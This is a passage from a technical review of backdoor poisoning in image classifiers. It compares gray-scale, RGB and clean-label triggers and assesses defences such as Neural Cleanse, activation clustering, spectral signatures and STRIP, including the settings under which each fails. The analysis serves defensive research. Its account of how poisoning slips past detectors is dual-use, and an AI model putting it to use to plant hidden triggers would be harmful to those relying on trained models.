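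The table doesn't clearly rank the triggers by difficulty. In the dense networks, the clean-label trigger had the smallest norm, which should make it the easiest to detect, but also by far the lowest ASR. The gray-scale trigger had the largest norm and the highest ASR. A defender who only wants to detect a backdoor would therefore rank the three triggers in the opposite order from one who needs a working copy of the trigger. After pruning, the gray-scale trigger ranked last on both measures.

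### How can the search find the right class but a useless pattern?

The reconstructed pattern for the clean-label attack had an ASR of 9.6% in the dense network, about what a model without a backdoor would score. The search still picked the right class, partly because the norm and the ASR refer to two different versions of the pattern.

Chen and colleagues compute the norm from the mask that the search produces, which has fractional values. Before measuring the ASR, however, they convert the mask to zeros and ones so that it covers the same area as the attacker's 5 × 5 patch. A norm of 48.6 could come from 486 pixel positions with a mask value of 0.1 each. The conversion would keep 25 of these at full strength and discard the other 461. A faint pattern that worked when spread over half the image could easily stop working after the conversion.

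The conversion does less harm if the original mask was already compact. This may partly explain why the pruned networks gave better patterns, since Chen and colleagues describe them as sparser and more clustered.

The noise images are another possible cause, since a pattern that works on noise may fail on photographs. When Chen and colleagues replaced the noise images with ten clean photographs for the RGB trigger, the ASR in the dense network rose from 48.0% to 77.2%, while the norm fell only from 78.7 to 65.6. They don't report the same check for the clean-label trigger.

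Small errors in a reconstructed trigger may also matter. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) treats a trigger's location and appearance as independent properties. Changing either one at test time could lower the ASR sharply, even when the other matched the training trigger. A reconstruction close to the attacker's patch but shifted or differently coloured might therefore fail.

### Would a defender have noticed the backdoor?

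In these results, the "detected" class is the one with the smallest norm. The search can identify the correct class without raising an alarm, because an alarm depends on the outlier test, which needs the norms of all ten classes.

Chen and colleagues print these norms only for a clean model, both dense and pruned. In the pruned model, they range from 240 to 476, with a median of 302. Replacing the class 1 norm in each clean set with the norm from each backdoored model gives a rough estimate of the outlier scores. A score above 2 would raise an alarm.

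| Trigger | Outlier score, dense network | Outlier score, pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Gray-scale | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| RGB | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Clean-label | 1.7 | 2.8 |

On this estimate, the search would have missed all three backdoors in the dense networks and flagged all three in the pruned ones. The clean pruned network would have correctly passed. But the scores are only a rough guide, because norms vary from model to model. Five classes in the clean dense model had norms below 196.8, the smallest norm in the dense gray-scale model.

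It is also unclear which class was the target. The main paper and the tables list it as class 1, but the appendix lists it as label 0. One table entry refers to class 10, so the tables may number the ten classes from 1 rather than 0. If so, the target's norm in the clean model is 254 rather than 107, and the search did not favour that class from the start. Repeating the estimate with this numbering leaves all six verdicts unchanged.

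### The three attacks differ in more than type

The main table does not establish that the trigger type decides how well the search works, mainly because the number of poisoned images also differs between the attacks. Chen and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, but they write in the appendix that they altered every image in the target class for the clean-label attack. That is 5,000 images, or 10% of the training set, ten times as many as for the other two attacks.

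This could have made the clean-label backdoor unusually easy to find after pruning, since backdoors planted with more poisoned images tend to leave stronger traces. The training set also contained no unaltered images of the target class, which strongly favored reliance on the patch, as in Turner and colleagues' test with a fully stamped class. The norm of 14.0 may therefore reflect this extreme setting more than the use of correct labels.

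The clean-label images also contain adversarial perturbations of at most eight levels per colour value, which the other images lack. If the clean-label result differs from the other two, the cause could be the correct labels, the perturbations or the number of images.

The colour of the clean-label patch is also unclear. The appendix calls it "colorful or black", so by colour it could belong with either the RGB or the gray-scale trigger. The same phrase suggests that the gray-scale trigger was a black square. Black is only one of many gray-scale patterns, and Abad and colleagues found that black and white squares can behave very differently. The comparison between "gray-scale" and "RGB" may therefore only compare a black square with one particular coloured patch.

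### How much results vary for a single trigger type

Chen and colleagues tested the RGB trigger in many more settings than the gray-scale and clean-label triggers. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results when they changed one part of the set-up and kept the same trigger type.

| Change from the main set-up | Right class, dense? | ASR, dense | Right class, pruned? | ASR, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
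| None | Yes | 48.0% | Yes | 99.6% |
| 10 clean images instead of noise | Yes | 77.2% | Yes | 99.7% |
| 100 clean images instead of noise | Yes | 72.6% | Yes | 99.8% |
| Patch in the bottom left corner | No | 10.5% | Yes | 86.7% |
| ResNet-18 | No | 13.0% | Yes | 81.8% |
| DenseNet-100 | Yes | 13.7% | Yes | 66.9% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 33.6% | Yes | 100.0% |

In the dense networks, the ASR for this one trigger type ranges from 10.5% to 77.2%. In the main comparison, the gray-scale trigger scored 23.4 percentage points higher than the RGB one. Giving the search ten clean photographs raised the RGB result by 29.2 points, enough to reverse that order. The clean-label result of 9.6% is close to that for an RGB patch in the bottom left corner.

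The pruned networks were more consistent, but their results still varied more between settings than between trigger types. The attack success rate was 91.2% with the gray-scale trigger and 99.6% with the RGB trigger, but it fell to 66.9% with an RGB trigger on DenseNet-100.

A pattern's norm does not reliably indicate its quality. On DenseNet-100, the dense network's pattern had a norm of only 6.4 but an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.7%. Pruning increased the norm to 67.8 and the ASR to 66.9%. In the dense ResNet-20s, using 100 clean images gave a norm of 174.6, more than twice that with noise, although the pattern from the clean images worked better.

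Chen and colleagues also varied the data set. On MNIST, the pattern from the dense network already had an ASR of 100%, so pruning could not improve it. Pruning raised the ASR from 54.0% to 98.9% on GTSRB and from 13.8% to 98.7% on CIFAR-100. The hardest test was YouTube Face, a face recognition task with 1,283 classes. There, the search picked the wrong class when run on the dense network, with an ASR of 6.2%, and the right class when run on the pruned one, with an ASR of 67.0%.

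Each table entry is a single value with no measure of spread or number of runs, so it is best read as the result of one run. A gap of eight points between two trigger types could therefore be chance.

The evidence that pruning helps is much stronger. Chen and colleagues report results for 15 combinations of trigger (including WaNet), network, data set and search images. The search found the right class in all 15 when the networks were pruned and in 11 when they were dense. Pruning never lowered the ASR of the reconstructed pattern. These results come from one research team, though, and depend on the score having picked out the right pruned network.

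Abad and colleagues provide independent evidence that the architecture can matter more than the trigger. They ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models backdoored with a green square, WaNet or ISSBA, using the setting with the highest attack success rate for each attack.

| Architecture | Green square | WaNet | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Flagged, right class | Flagged, class not identified | Flagged, several classes |
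| AlexNet | Flagged, right class | Missed | Flagged, several classes |
| VGG-19 | Missed | Flagged, class not identified | Flagged, several classes |
| GoogLeNet | Flagged, wrong class | Missed | Missed |

On VGG-19, Neural Cleanse flagged both of the subtle triggers that cover the whole image but missed the visible square in a fixed place, which is the kind of trigger it should find most easily. Abad and colleagues don't report results for clean models, so some of the alarms may have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

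### When the score picks the wrong network

The ASR of 99.8% for the clean-label trigger comes from a successful case. Chen and colleagues repeated the clean-label experiment with ten random seeds, and in three of them the score failed to locate the pruned network that best kept the backdoor. They call clean-label triggers one of the most challenging attacks for their method.

With three failures in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The result is also hard to compare with the RGB trigger's, because Chen and colleagues report only that at least seven fine-tuning steps were generally enough for that trigger. Even if all ten RGB runs had succeeded, the difference between ten and seven successes would not be statistically significant (p = 0.21 in Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

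The score can also be wrong for models without a backdoor. It indicated a false peak in two of ten runs on clean training data, so a defender who relied on it alone would have raised a false alarm in those two. Reconstructing the trigger provides a second check, because no class in a clean model should have an unusually small norm. Chen and colleagues print ten norms for a clean pruned network that fit this pattern, but they don't say whether the network came from one of the two runs with a false peak.

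When WaNet was run without its random noise, pruning raised the attack success rate of the reconstructed patch from 40.1% to 96.7%, but with the noise on, the search failed even after pruning.

The noise is central to the attack. As Abad and colleagues describe it, the attacker adds both a warp and noise to 20% of the training images and leaves their labels correct. The model therefore learns to respond to the exact warp and ignore similar distortions, so a search for patches has fewer alternative triggers to find. The reported success applies to a simplified WaNet. The failure suggests that pruning can't make up for searching for the wrong kind of trigger.

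### How to isolate colour and labels

A fair comparison would vary the patch's colour and the labels separately, for example with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in each of four groups.

| | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gray-scale patch | 500 images from other classes | 500 images from the target class |
| RGB patch | 500 images from other classes | 500 images from the target class |

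The gray-scale and RGB patches should differ only in how their colour channels relate. The experimenter could make the gray-scale patch by drawing one random value per pixel and copying it to all three channels, and the RGB patch by drawing a separate value for each channel from the same range. Each channel would then have the same spread of values in both patches, and both patches would differ equally, on average, from the picture underneath. Comparing a black square with a bright coloured pattern would not achieve this. Using a new random patch for each model would show whether the result holds for that type of trigger or only for one pattern.

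The effect of the labels is harder to isolate, because clean-label attacks usually also need calculated changes to the images. An experimenter can account for this by training extra models on falsely labelled images with changes of the same strength. If these models are as hard to inspect as the clean-label ones, the changes are the likely cause of the difficulty. If they are easier to inspect, either the labels or the choice of source images matters, since clean-label attacks can only use images from the target class.

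The other settings should be the same in all groups:

- the position and size of the patch
- the architecture and the training procedure, including any random flips and crops
- the images used in the search and the way the experimenter converts the mask
- the set of target classes, with each class serving as the target equally often, because norms differ between classes even in a clean model

Clean-label backdoors are often weaker, so the experimenter should also report the attack success rate of the attacker's real trigger for each model. They could then compare only models with similar success rates, and report how many models each attack failed to backdoor.

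Ten models per group would be too few to detect moderate differences. With 20 per group, 20 detections in one group and 14 in another would be a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The experiment would then need 140 models, with 20 in each of the four groups, 20 in each of the two extra groups with altered images, and 20 clean models to measure false alarms. Neural Cleanse could examine these directly, but the pruning method needs about 35 rounds of retraining per model, so testing it would take close to 5,000 training runs.

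Earlier studies have done parts of this experiment. The study of patch colour by Abad and colleagues controlled the other settings, but it used only false labels and measured attack success. Their test of Neural Cleanse covered one patch colour, and they leave the effect of trigger settings on defences to future work. They discuss two earlier comparisons. One used only black triggers, and the other used white and yellow triggers on traffic signs but did not analyse the effect of colour.

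Tajalli and colleagues (2026) compared patch attacks with clean-label attacks. They found that clean-label attacks can make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones by their features, though this depends on how well the attack works. The groups of attacks differ in both trigger and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Repeating the original experiment would also require rebuilding parts of it. When a software index last copied the description of Chen and colleagues' public code in March 2025, the code included scripts and a trained model for the RGB trigger on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues promised more models in that description but listed none for the gray-scale or clean-label triggers.

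## Can poisoned images be found in the training data?

Labels matter much more when searching the training data than when searching the finished model. In a poisoned-label attack, every poisoned image has the wrong label, such as a frog labeled "truck", whereas in a clean-label attack the poisoned images are labeled correctly.

### Checking labels against pictures

The simplest check is whether each label fits its image. People can judge this well, but CIFAR-10 alone has 50,000 training images, so defenders usually rank the images with software and inspect only the most suspicious ones. Turner and colleagues found over a fifth of their mislabelled images this way. Had they inspected the same number of images at random, they would have found fewer than one mislabelled image on average.

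A nearest-neighbour check compares each image with the training images whose features are most similar. If most neighbours of a picture labelled "truck" are labelled "frog", the "truck" label is probably wrong. The features should come from a network that has not learned from the suspect labels, because a backdoored network may place all the stamped images close together. The neighbours of a poisoned image would then be other poisoned images with the same false label.

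A vision-language model, which learns from captioned pictures to score how well a text fits a picture, can also do the checking. The defender can compare the score for "a photo of a truck" with the scores for the other nine classes. CLIP, the best-known model of this type, learned from pictures collected on the web, so an attacker might have poisoned it too. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) cites evidence that 400 poisoned pairs out of 400 million are enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP. Such a backdoor would spoil the check only if the inspected images contained the same trigger.

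None of these checks can detect a stamped picture of a truck labelled "truck". Feature collision is a partial exception. The label fits the picture but not its features, so a nearest-neighbour check may detect the mismatch. Guo and colleagues describe such a defence, called deep k-NN.

### How much of the class is poisoned?

Most other methods compare the images within one class and look for a group that differs from the rest. Their success depends on the poisoned share of that class, which can be much higher than the poisoning rate for the whole training set.

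Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger on 500 pictures of frogs, cats and ships and labels them "truck". The truck class now contains 5,000 genuine trucks and 500 poisoned images, which make up 9% of the class. This is close to ideal for the defender because the poisoned images are a small minority and show the wrong objects. If the attacker instead stamps 500 of the genuine trucks, 10% of the class is poisoned, but every image in it shows a truck.

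| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate | Share of target class, false labels | Share of target class, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 500 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 100% |

At low poisoning rates, the two kinds of attack poison almost equal shares of the class and differ mainly in what the poisoned images show. At high rates, the difference in shares matters too. A clean-label attack reaches half of the class with 2,500 images, while an attack with false labels needs 5,000. If a clean-label attack alters all 5,000 trucks, as in the experiment in *Quarantine*, no clean trucks remain for comparison.

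Mislabeled images can also outnumber the genuine ones in a class when classes are small. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, with 500 per class. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a BadNets attack adds 5,000 mislabeled images to a class with 500 genuine ones, so 91% of the class is poisoned. A search for outliers would then tend to flag the genuine images.

An attacker can keep the class sizes unchanged by replacing genuine images instead of adding to them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this with photographs of five types of flower. Replacing 10% of one class poisoned between 1.7% and 2.5% of the whole set, depending on the class. The networks were about as accurate on validation images from the poisoned set as on clean ones, so the poisoning could not be detected from their accuracy.

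### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one behind *Quarantine*, describe an early method that tries to split each class into genuine and poisoned images. They train a network on the suspect data, run every training image through it and record the activity of the last hidden layer, just before the network computes its class scores. They compress each image's activity to ten numbers and use k-means, a standard grouping procedure, to divide each class in two.

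The network labels a genuine truck "truck" based on its truck features, but it gives a poisoned frog the same label based on frog features plus the trigger. The two images should therefore produce different activations in the last hidden layer.

K-means also splits a clean class into two groups, so the defender needs a second test to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest test compares the sizes of the two groups. Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while classes with 15% poisoned images split 85/15. This test assumes the defender can set an upper limit on the poisoned share that is well below half.

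Chen and colleagues also tried the silhouette score, which is high when two groups are compact and far apart. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned image classes and from 0.08 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap. Their most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the new network classifies most of the images labelled "truck" in that group as frogs, they are probably poisoned.

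With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, Chen and colleagues correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the method depends on the network's features. On LISA, a collection of American traffic signs, they classified every image correctly when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. They couldn't plant a working backdoor on LISA with 10% or less.

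These attacks used visible triggers and simple data sets. Guo and colleagues report that the features of poisoned and clean images are harder to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

When poisoned images are correctly labelled, there is much less reason to expect them to form a separate group from the clean ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method works because poisoned images resemble their source class, which the network has to distinguish from the target class. In a clean-label attack, the source and target classes are the same. The retraining test could also fail. A network trained without the stamped trucks would probably still recognise them as trucks, so the defender would conclude that the group is clean. Adversarial perturbations might change this outcome, because they give the trucks features of another class.

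### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a suspicion score instead of dividing the class into groups. They also train a network on the suspect data and take each image's features from one of its last layers. For each class, they calculate the average feature vector r̄ and the direction v in which the features vary most, called the top singular vector. The score of an image with features r is:

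score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

The score measures how far an image lies from the class average along the direction v. A group of poisoned images with unusual features stretches the class towards itself, so v should point roughly at the group.

The scores depend on how much of the class is poisoned. Suppose, for simplicity, that all genuine trucks lie at 0 along v and all poisoned images at 10. With 5,000 genuine and 500 poisoned images, the average is 0.91, so the genuine trucks score 0.91², or 0.8, and the poisoned images score 9.09², or 83. If half of the class is poisoned, the average is 5 and every image scores 25. If the whole class is poisoned, the average is 10 and every image scores 0.

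Real features are spread out, so the two groups also have to be far enough apart. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the distance between the groups' averages is at least √(6/ε) times σ. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below half, and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation within each group in any direction. The required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks, from about 8σ at 9% to about 24σ at 1%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the lowest threshold.

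They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 mislabelled images, using a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 tests in their main table. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack in that test had also been the weakest, with an ASR of 74.2%. After retraining, the ASR was always within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

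The procedure also removes many clean images. It doesn't identify the target class, so it removes the highest-scoring images from every class, 1.5 times as many from each as the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned. If the defender's limit is 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of these 7,500 images are clean, which is a false-alarm rate of 14%. The retrained networks still had a clean accuracy of 92% to 93%, so losing these images did little harm on CIFAR-10, though it might do more on a data set with rare but important examples.

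Tran and colleagues report that a gray pixel on planes labelled "bird" increased the bird class's largest singular value, which measures its spread along v, by 35%. A brown pixel on cars labelled "cat" increased the cat class's value by 85%. The brown pixel left the clearer trace, but colour may not be the reason, because the two triggers also differed in position, source class and target class.

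The direction of greatest variation, v, may not reflect the poison, because trucks also vary in angle, size and background, and this variation can be larger than the effect of the trigger. SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) is designed to correct for this. It first estimates how the clean images vary, using statistics that a minority of unusual images barely affect. It then rescales the features so that this variation is equal in all directions, which makes the effect of the poison easier to see. The estimate describes whichever group is larger, so SPECTRE also works only if most images in the class are clean.

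SPECTRE's results vary between data sets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against an attack on distilled data, small artificial training sets that stand in for large ones. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean images in some tests on house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, a set of photographs.

### Spectral signatures with correct labels

Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned images have correct labels and the patch is not visible. The target class had 100 poisoned images among about 800 clean ones. They ran the detector on that class alone and let it flag 135 images. It flagged none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half of them for one pair.

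Flagging 135 images at random would have found about 15 of the poisoned ones. Finding none means that the poisoned images tended to lie closer to the class average than the clean ones did, so the score was worse than random flagging for those pairs. Saha and colleagues also observed little separation between the features of poisoned and clean images. Attackers can design poisoned images to blend into the target class in this way.

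### Testing how a network responds to each image

Other methods rely on differences in behaviour rather than separate groups of features. In *ASSET* (2023), the defender creates such a difference by training a network to do well on a small clean set and, at the same time, badly on the suspect data. The two goals roughly cancel for clean images in the suspect data, because these resemble the clean set. Only the second goal applies to poisoned images, so their error stays high.

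*ASSET* covers both kinds of label, but at very different poisoning rates.

| Attack | Labels | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | False | 5% |
| Blend | False | 5% |
| WaNet | False | 10% |
| ISSBA | False | 1% |
| LC (Turner and colleagues' attack) | Correct | 1% |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct | 1% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 0.05% |

In a data set the size of CIFAR-10, these rates amount to between 25 images for Narcissus and 5,000 for WaNet. If a detector averages lower on the clean-label attacks, the smaller number of poisoned images could be the reason. The average also depends on how researchers classify the attacks. *ASSET* lists WaNet among the attacks with false labels, while Lukas and Kerschbaum call it clean-label.

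META-SIFT, from *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), looks for images that are almost certainly clean. Many detectors need a clean reserve set, and META-SIFT can build one from the suspect data. The search takes minutes and can select about 5% of the data set with confidence, the same share that Wu and colleagues set aside in their benchmark.

This detection method rests on the idea that a network trained only on clean images will have a high error on poisoned ones, however the attacker made them. This is plausible for an image of a frog labeled "truck". But if the image shows a truck with a small stamp and the correct label, such a network would probably still predict "truck" and have a low error. The idea is more plausible for clean-label attacks that also add adversarial perturbations to the images.

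Scaled-prediction consistency (SPC) multiplies an image's pixel values by a factor such as 2, 3 or 12, caps them at 255 and checks whether the network's prediction changes. An ordinary picture soon becomes too bright to recognise, but a trigger may keep working, so an image whose prediction stays the same for most factors is suspicious. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) develops SPC into a search for the best division of the data into poisoned and clean images, and evaluates it on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

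SPC doesn't compare labels with pictures, so it could in principle find a stamped truck with the correct label if the network responds strongly to the stamp. The trigger's colour could matter more. Black (0, 0, 0) and white (255, 255, 255) stay the same at every scaling factor, but at a factor of 3, an RGB pixel of (200, 40, 90) becomes (255, 120, 255) and a mid-gray pixel becomes white. The test may therefore work better on black and white patches than on other colours, unless the network also responds to the altered patch.

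### Is a trigger different from an ordinary feature?

All these methods assume that poisoned images differ from clean ones in some particular way. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that some assumption is unavoidable, because without one a method can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data.

In their first example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a picture from another class. Each altered training picture shows a cat in a hat, which could easily occur in an unpoisoned data set, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag it.

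Their second example is the tennis ball in the ordinary ImageNet data, which is such a strong clue that adding one to another picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". An attacker could use it as a trigger without tampering with the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers found in models that nobody had attacked. Images with these triggers were mixed with clean ones and clustered. The silhouette scores of the mixed sets overlapped with those of clean sets, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

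Detection is still possible, but each detector relies on an assumption that can fail. Clustering fails if poisoned and clean images have similar features, and a search for small patches fails if the trigger is large. Jin and colleagues' inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. A correctly labeled truck image stamped with a trigger can violate this assumption, because it is still a useful example of a truck.

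### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength by the effect of one more training example. Let g(k) be the network's average margin on images with the feature when k training images contain it. The margin is the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score. The strength is then:

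s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A network trained without poisoned images rarely labels a frog with the trigger "truck", so g(0) is low. If the backdoor works, g is high once all the poisoned images are in the training set, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the weaker one first.

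Khaddaj and colleagues estimate strength without knowing the trigger. They train 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and use the results to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the margin on each of the others. Poisoned images should strongly support each other, so the method searches for groups of images with the greatest mutual influence. It then removes the 10% of training images that appear most often in such groups. Training the networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors for each experiment, which limits the method to small data sets.

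The experiments used three triggers, which were one black pixel, a 3 × 3 black square and a three-part trigger. With the three-part trigger, each poisoned training image contains one of three patterns, and the attacker adds all three to a test image. The results tables list the type of attack and the poisoning rate but not the trigger, so they don't show which trigger was hardest to find. The pixel and the square are gray-scale, so the experiments tell us little about coloured patches.

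The table shows the ASR of a new network trained on the images each method did not remove. "Strongest feature" is the method by Khaddaj and colleagues.

| Labels and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| False, 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
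| False, 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| False, 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct, with perturbations, 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct, with perturbations, 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct, stamp only, 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Correct, stamp only, 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

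Spectral signatures did better against the clean-label attacks than against most of those with false labels, although correct labels would be expected to make poisoned images harder to find. The perturbations are a likely reason, since they make a truck an outlier by giving it the features of another class. When the attacker stamped the images without perturbing them, spectral signatures removed the backdoor less completely.

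The poor results with false labels also contrast with those of Tran and colleagues. The poisoned share of the class may explain part of the difference. At a 5% poisoning rate, falsely labeled images make up about a third of the class, while Tran and colleagues poisoned at most 9%. This explains the first row less well, because the share there is about 13%. The network and training procedure also differed, and Khaddaj and colleagues used their own version of the method. Mądry co-wrote both papers, so a careless reimplementation is less likely.

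The new strongest-feature method reduced the ASR to below 4% in every test, but ISPL reduced it further in the first six. ISPL also lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in those tests, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the strongest-feature method. The strongest-feature method had a clear advantage only when the attacker stamped the trigger on correctly labelled images without otherwise perturbing them, where ISPL's assumption is weakest.

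The poisoning rates in the clean-label tests are hard to interpret. Khaddaj and colleagues define the attacker's budget as a share of the training set, so 10% would mean stamping all 5,000 images of the target class. Turner and colleagues found that a network trained this way misclassifies unstamped images of that class. Yet clean accuracy in the clean-label tests was about 87%, the same as in the other tests. The rates may instead be shares of the target class, in which case 10% would mean 500 images.

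A large amount of poison can also hide a backdoor from this method. In one test with false labels and a 5% poisoning rate, every random half of the data contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50% raised the AUROC to 0.99. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate would have to try several subset sizes and train a separate set of networks for each.

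### Replacing the labels

A defender who can't find the poisoned images can stop relying on the given labels. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* with gray-scale, RGB and clean-label triggers, all 5 × 5 patches in the lower right corner. The clean-label attack used a gray-scale patch and adversarial perturbations.

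Pal and colleagues treated 20% of CIFAR-10 as labelled data and the rest as unlabelled. They trained a network on the labelled part, used it to relabel all the images, and retrained it on the new labels in several rounds. This didn't help on its own, because the backdoored network gave triggered images the target label again. They therefore cropped the labelled images and turned them upside down before relabelling them, to disrupt the trigger.

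| Trigger | Poisoned share of the unlabelled images | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-scale | 10% | 100% | 75.0% |
| RGB | 10% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Gray-scale | 1% | 100% | 2.4% |
| RGB | 1% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Clean-label | 2.5% (25% of the target class) | 99.6% | 44.9% |

The gray-scale trigger was harder to remove than the RGB one at a poisoning rate of 10% but slightly easier at 1%. With all of CIFAR-10 as labelled data and 500,000 extra unlabelled images, 1% of them poisoned, the final ASRs for the two triggers were almost equal, at 14.4% and 14.3%. The poisoning rate had a much larger effect than colour. Reducing it from 10% to 1% lowered the final ASR for the gray-scale trigger by 73 percentage points, while the largest gap between the two triggers was 24 points.

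The clean-label attack's poisoning rate was between 1% and 10%, and its result falls between the results for those two rates, so it doesn't show that correct labels made the backdoor harder to remove. The labelled data also differed, with 5% of the images poisoned in the clean-label attack and 10% in the other two.

The treatment lowered clean accuracy from about 82% to between 70% and 73%. Pal and colleagues also tried grouping the images by features that a network had learned without labels, then giving each group its most common label. This reduced the ASR of the gray-scale trigger to 0.9% at a poisoning rate of 10%, with a clean accuracy of 72%. They did not try it on the RGB or clean-label triggers.

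## Can images that carry a trigger be caught when the model is in use?

Correct labels help an attacker only when someone checks the training data. A detector running while the model is in use has a new image and the model's response to it, but not the training labels. Suppose the model classifies a frog image carrying the trigger as "truck". The detector receives the same image and the same wrong answer whether the attacker added the trigger to mislabelled frogs or to correctly labelled trucks in the training data. Detection should therefore depend more on the trigger's appearance and the strength of the model's response than on the training labels.

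When the model is in use, most detectors alter the input image and check whether the model's prediction changes. They alter it in different ways, each of which catches some triggers better than others.

### Mixing the image with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) mixes each incoming image with 100 clean ones. When a clean picture of a frog is mixed with one of a ship or a horse, the model usually has low confidence in any class. If the frog picture carries a strong trigger, the model still predicts the target class with high confidence, whatever the other picture shows.

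STRIP measures the uncertainty as entropy. If yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, the entropy of one mixed image is:

H = −Σ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 50% to "frog", 25% to "ship" and 25% to "horse" for a mixed image. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If the model assigns 99% to "truck" and 1% to one other class, the entropy is 0.08. STRIP averages the entropy over the 100 mixed images and flags the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

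This average measures how sure the model is about each mixture, not whether its answer stays the same. If the model labelled one mixture "ship" and the next "horse", each with 99% confidence, the average entropy would also be 0.08. The rule works because mixtures of clean pictures rarely produce such confident answers.

The defender chooses a false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and sets the threshold using clean images alone. They fit a normal distribution to the images' entropies and find the point below which 1% should fall. For one CIFAR-10 model, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, so the threshold is about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. The actual false-alarm rate should match the chosen one as long as the entropies follow a normal distribution. The table gives the results for a rate of 1%, with 2,000 triggered images per row.

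| Data set | Trigger | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Square of nine pixels | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart shape the size of the image | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0% |

STRIP does not rely on the trigger's size, so large triggers do not cause it the problems they cause Neural Cleanse. Gao and colleagues overlaid a Hello Kitty picture on entire CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency, which corresponds to m = 0.3 in the stamping formula. The highest entropy among triggered images was 0.0024, below the clean images' minimum of 0.0035, so a threshold between the two values would make no errors. Even with a patch at 90% transparency, STRIP missed only 0.1% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

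STRIP works poorly when the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the image. In one test, Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but seldom on ships and trucks. They conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered images for comparison.

### Moving parts of the image

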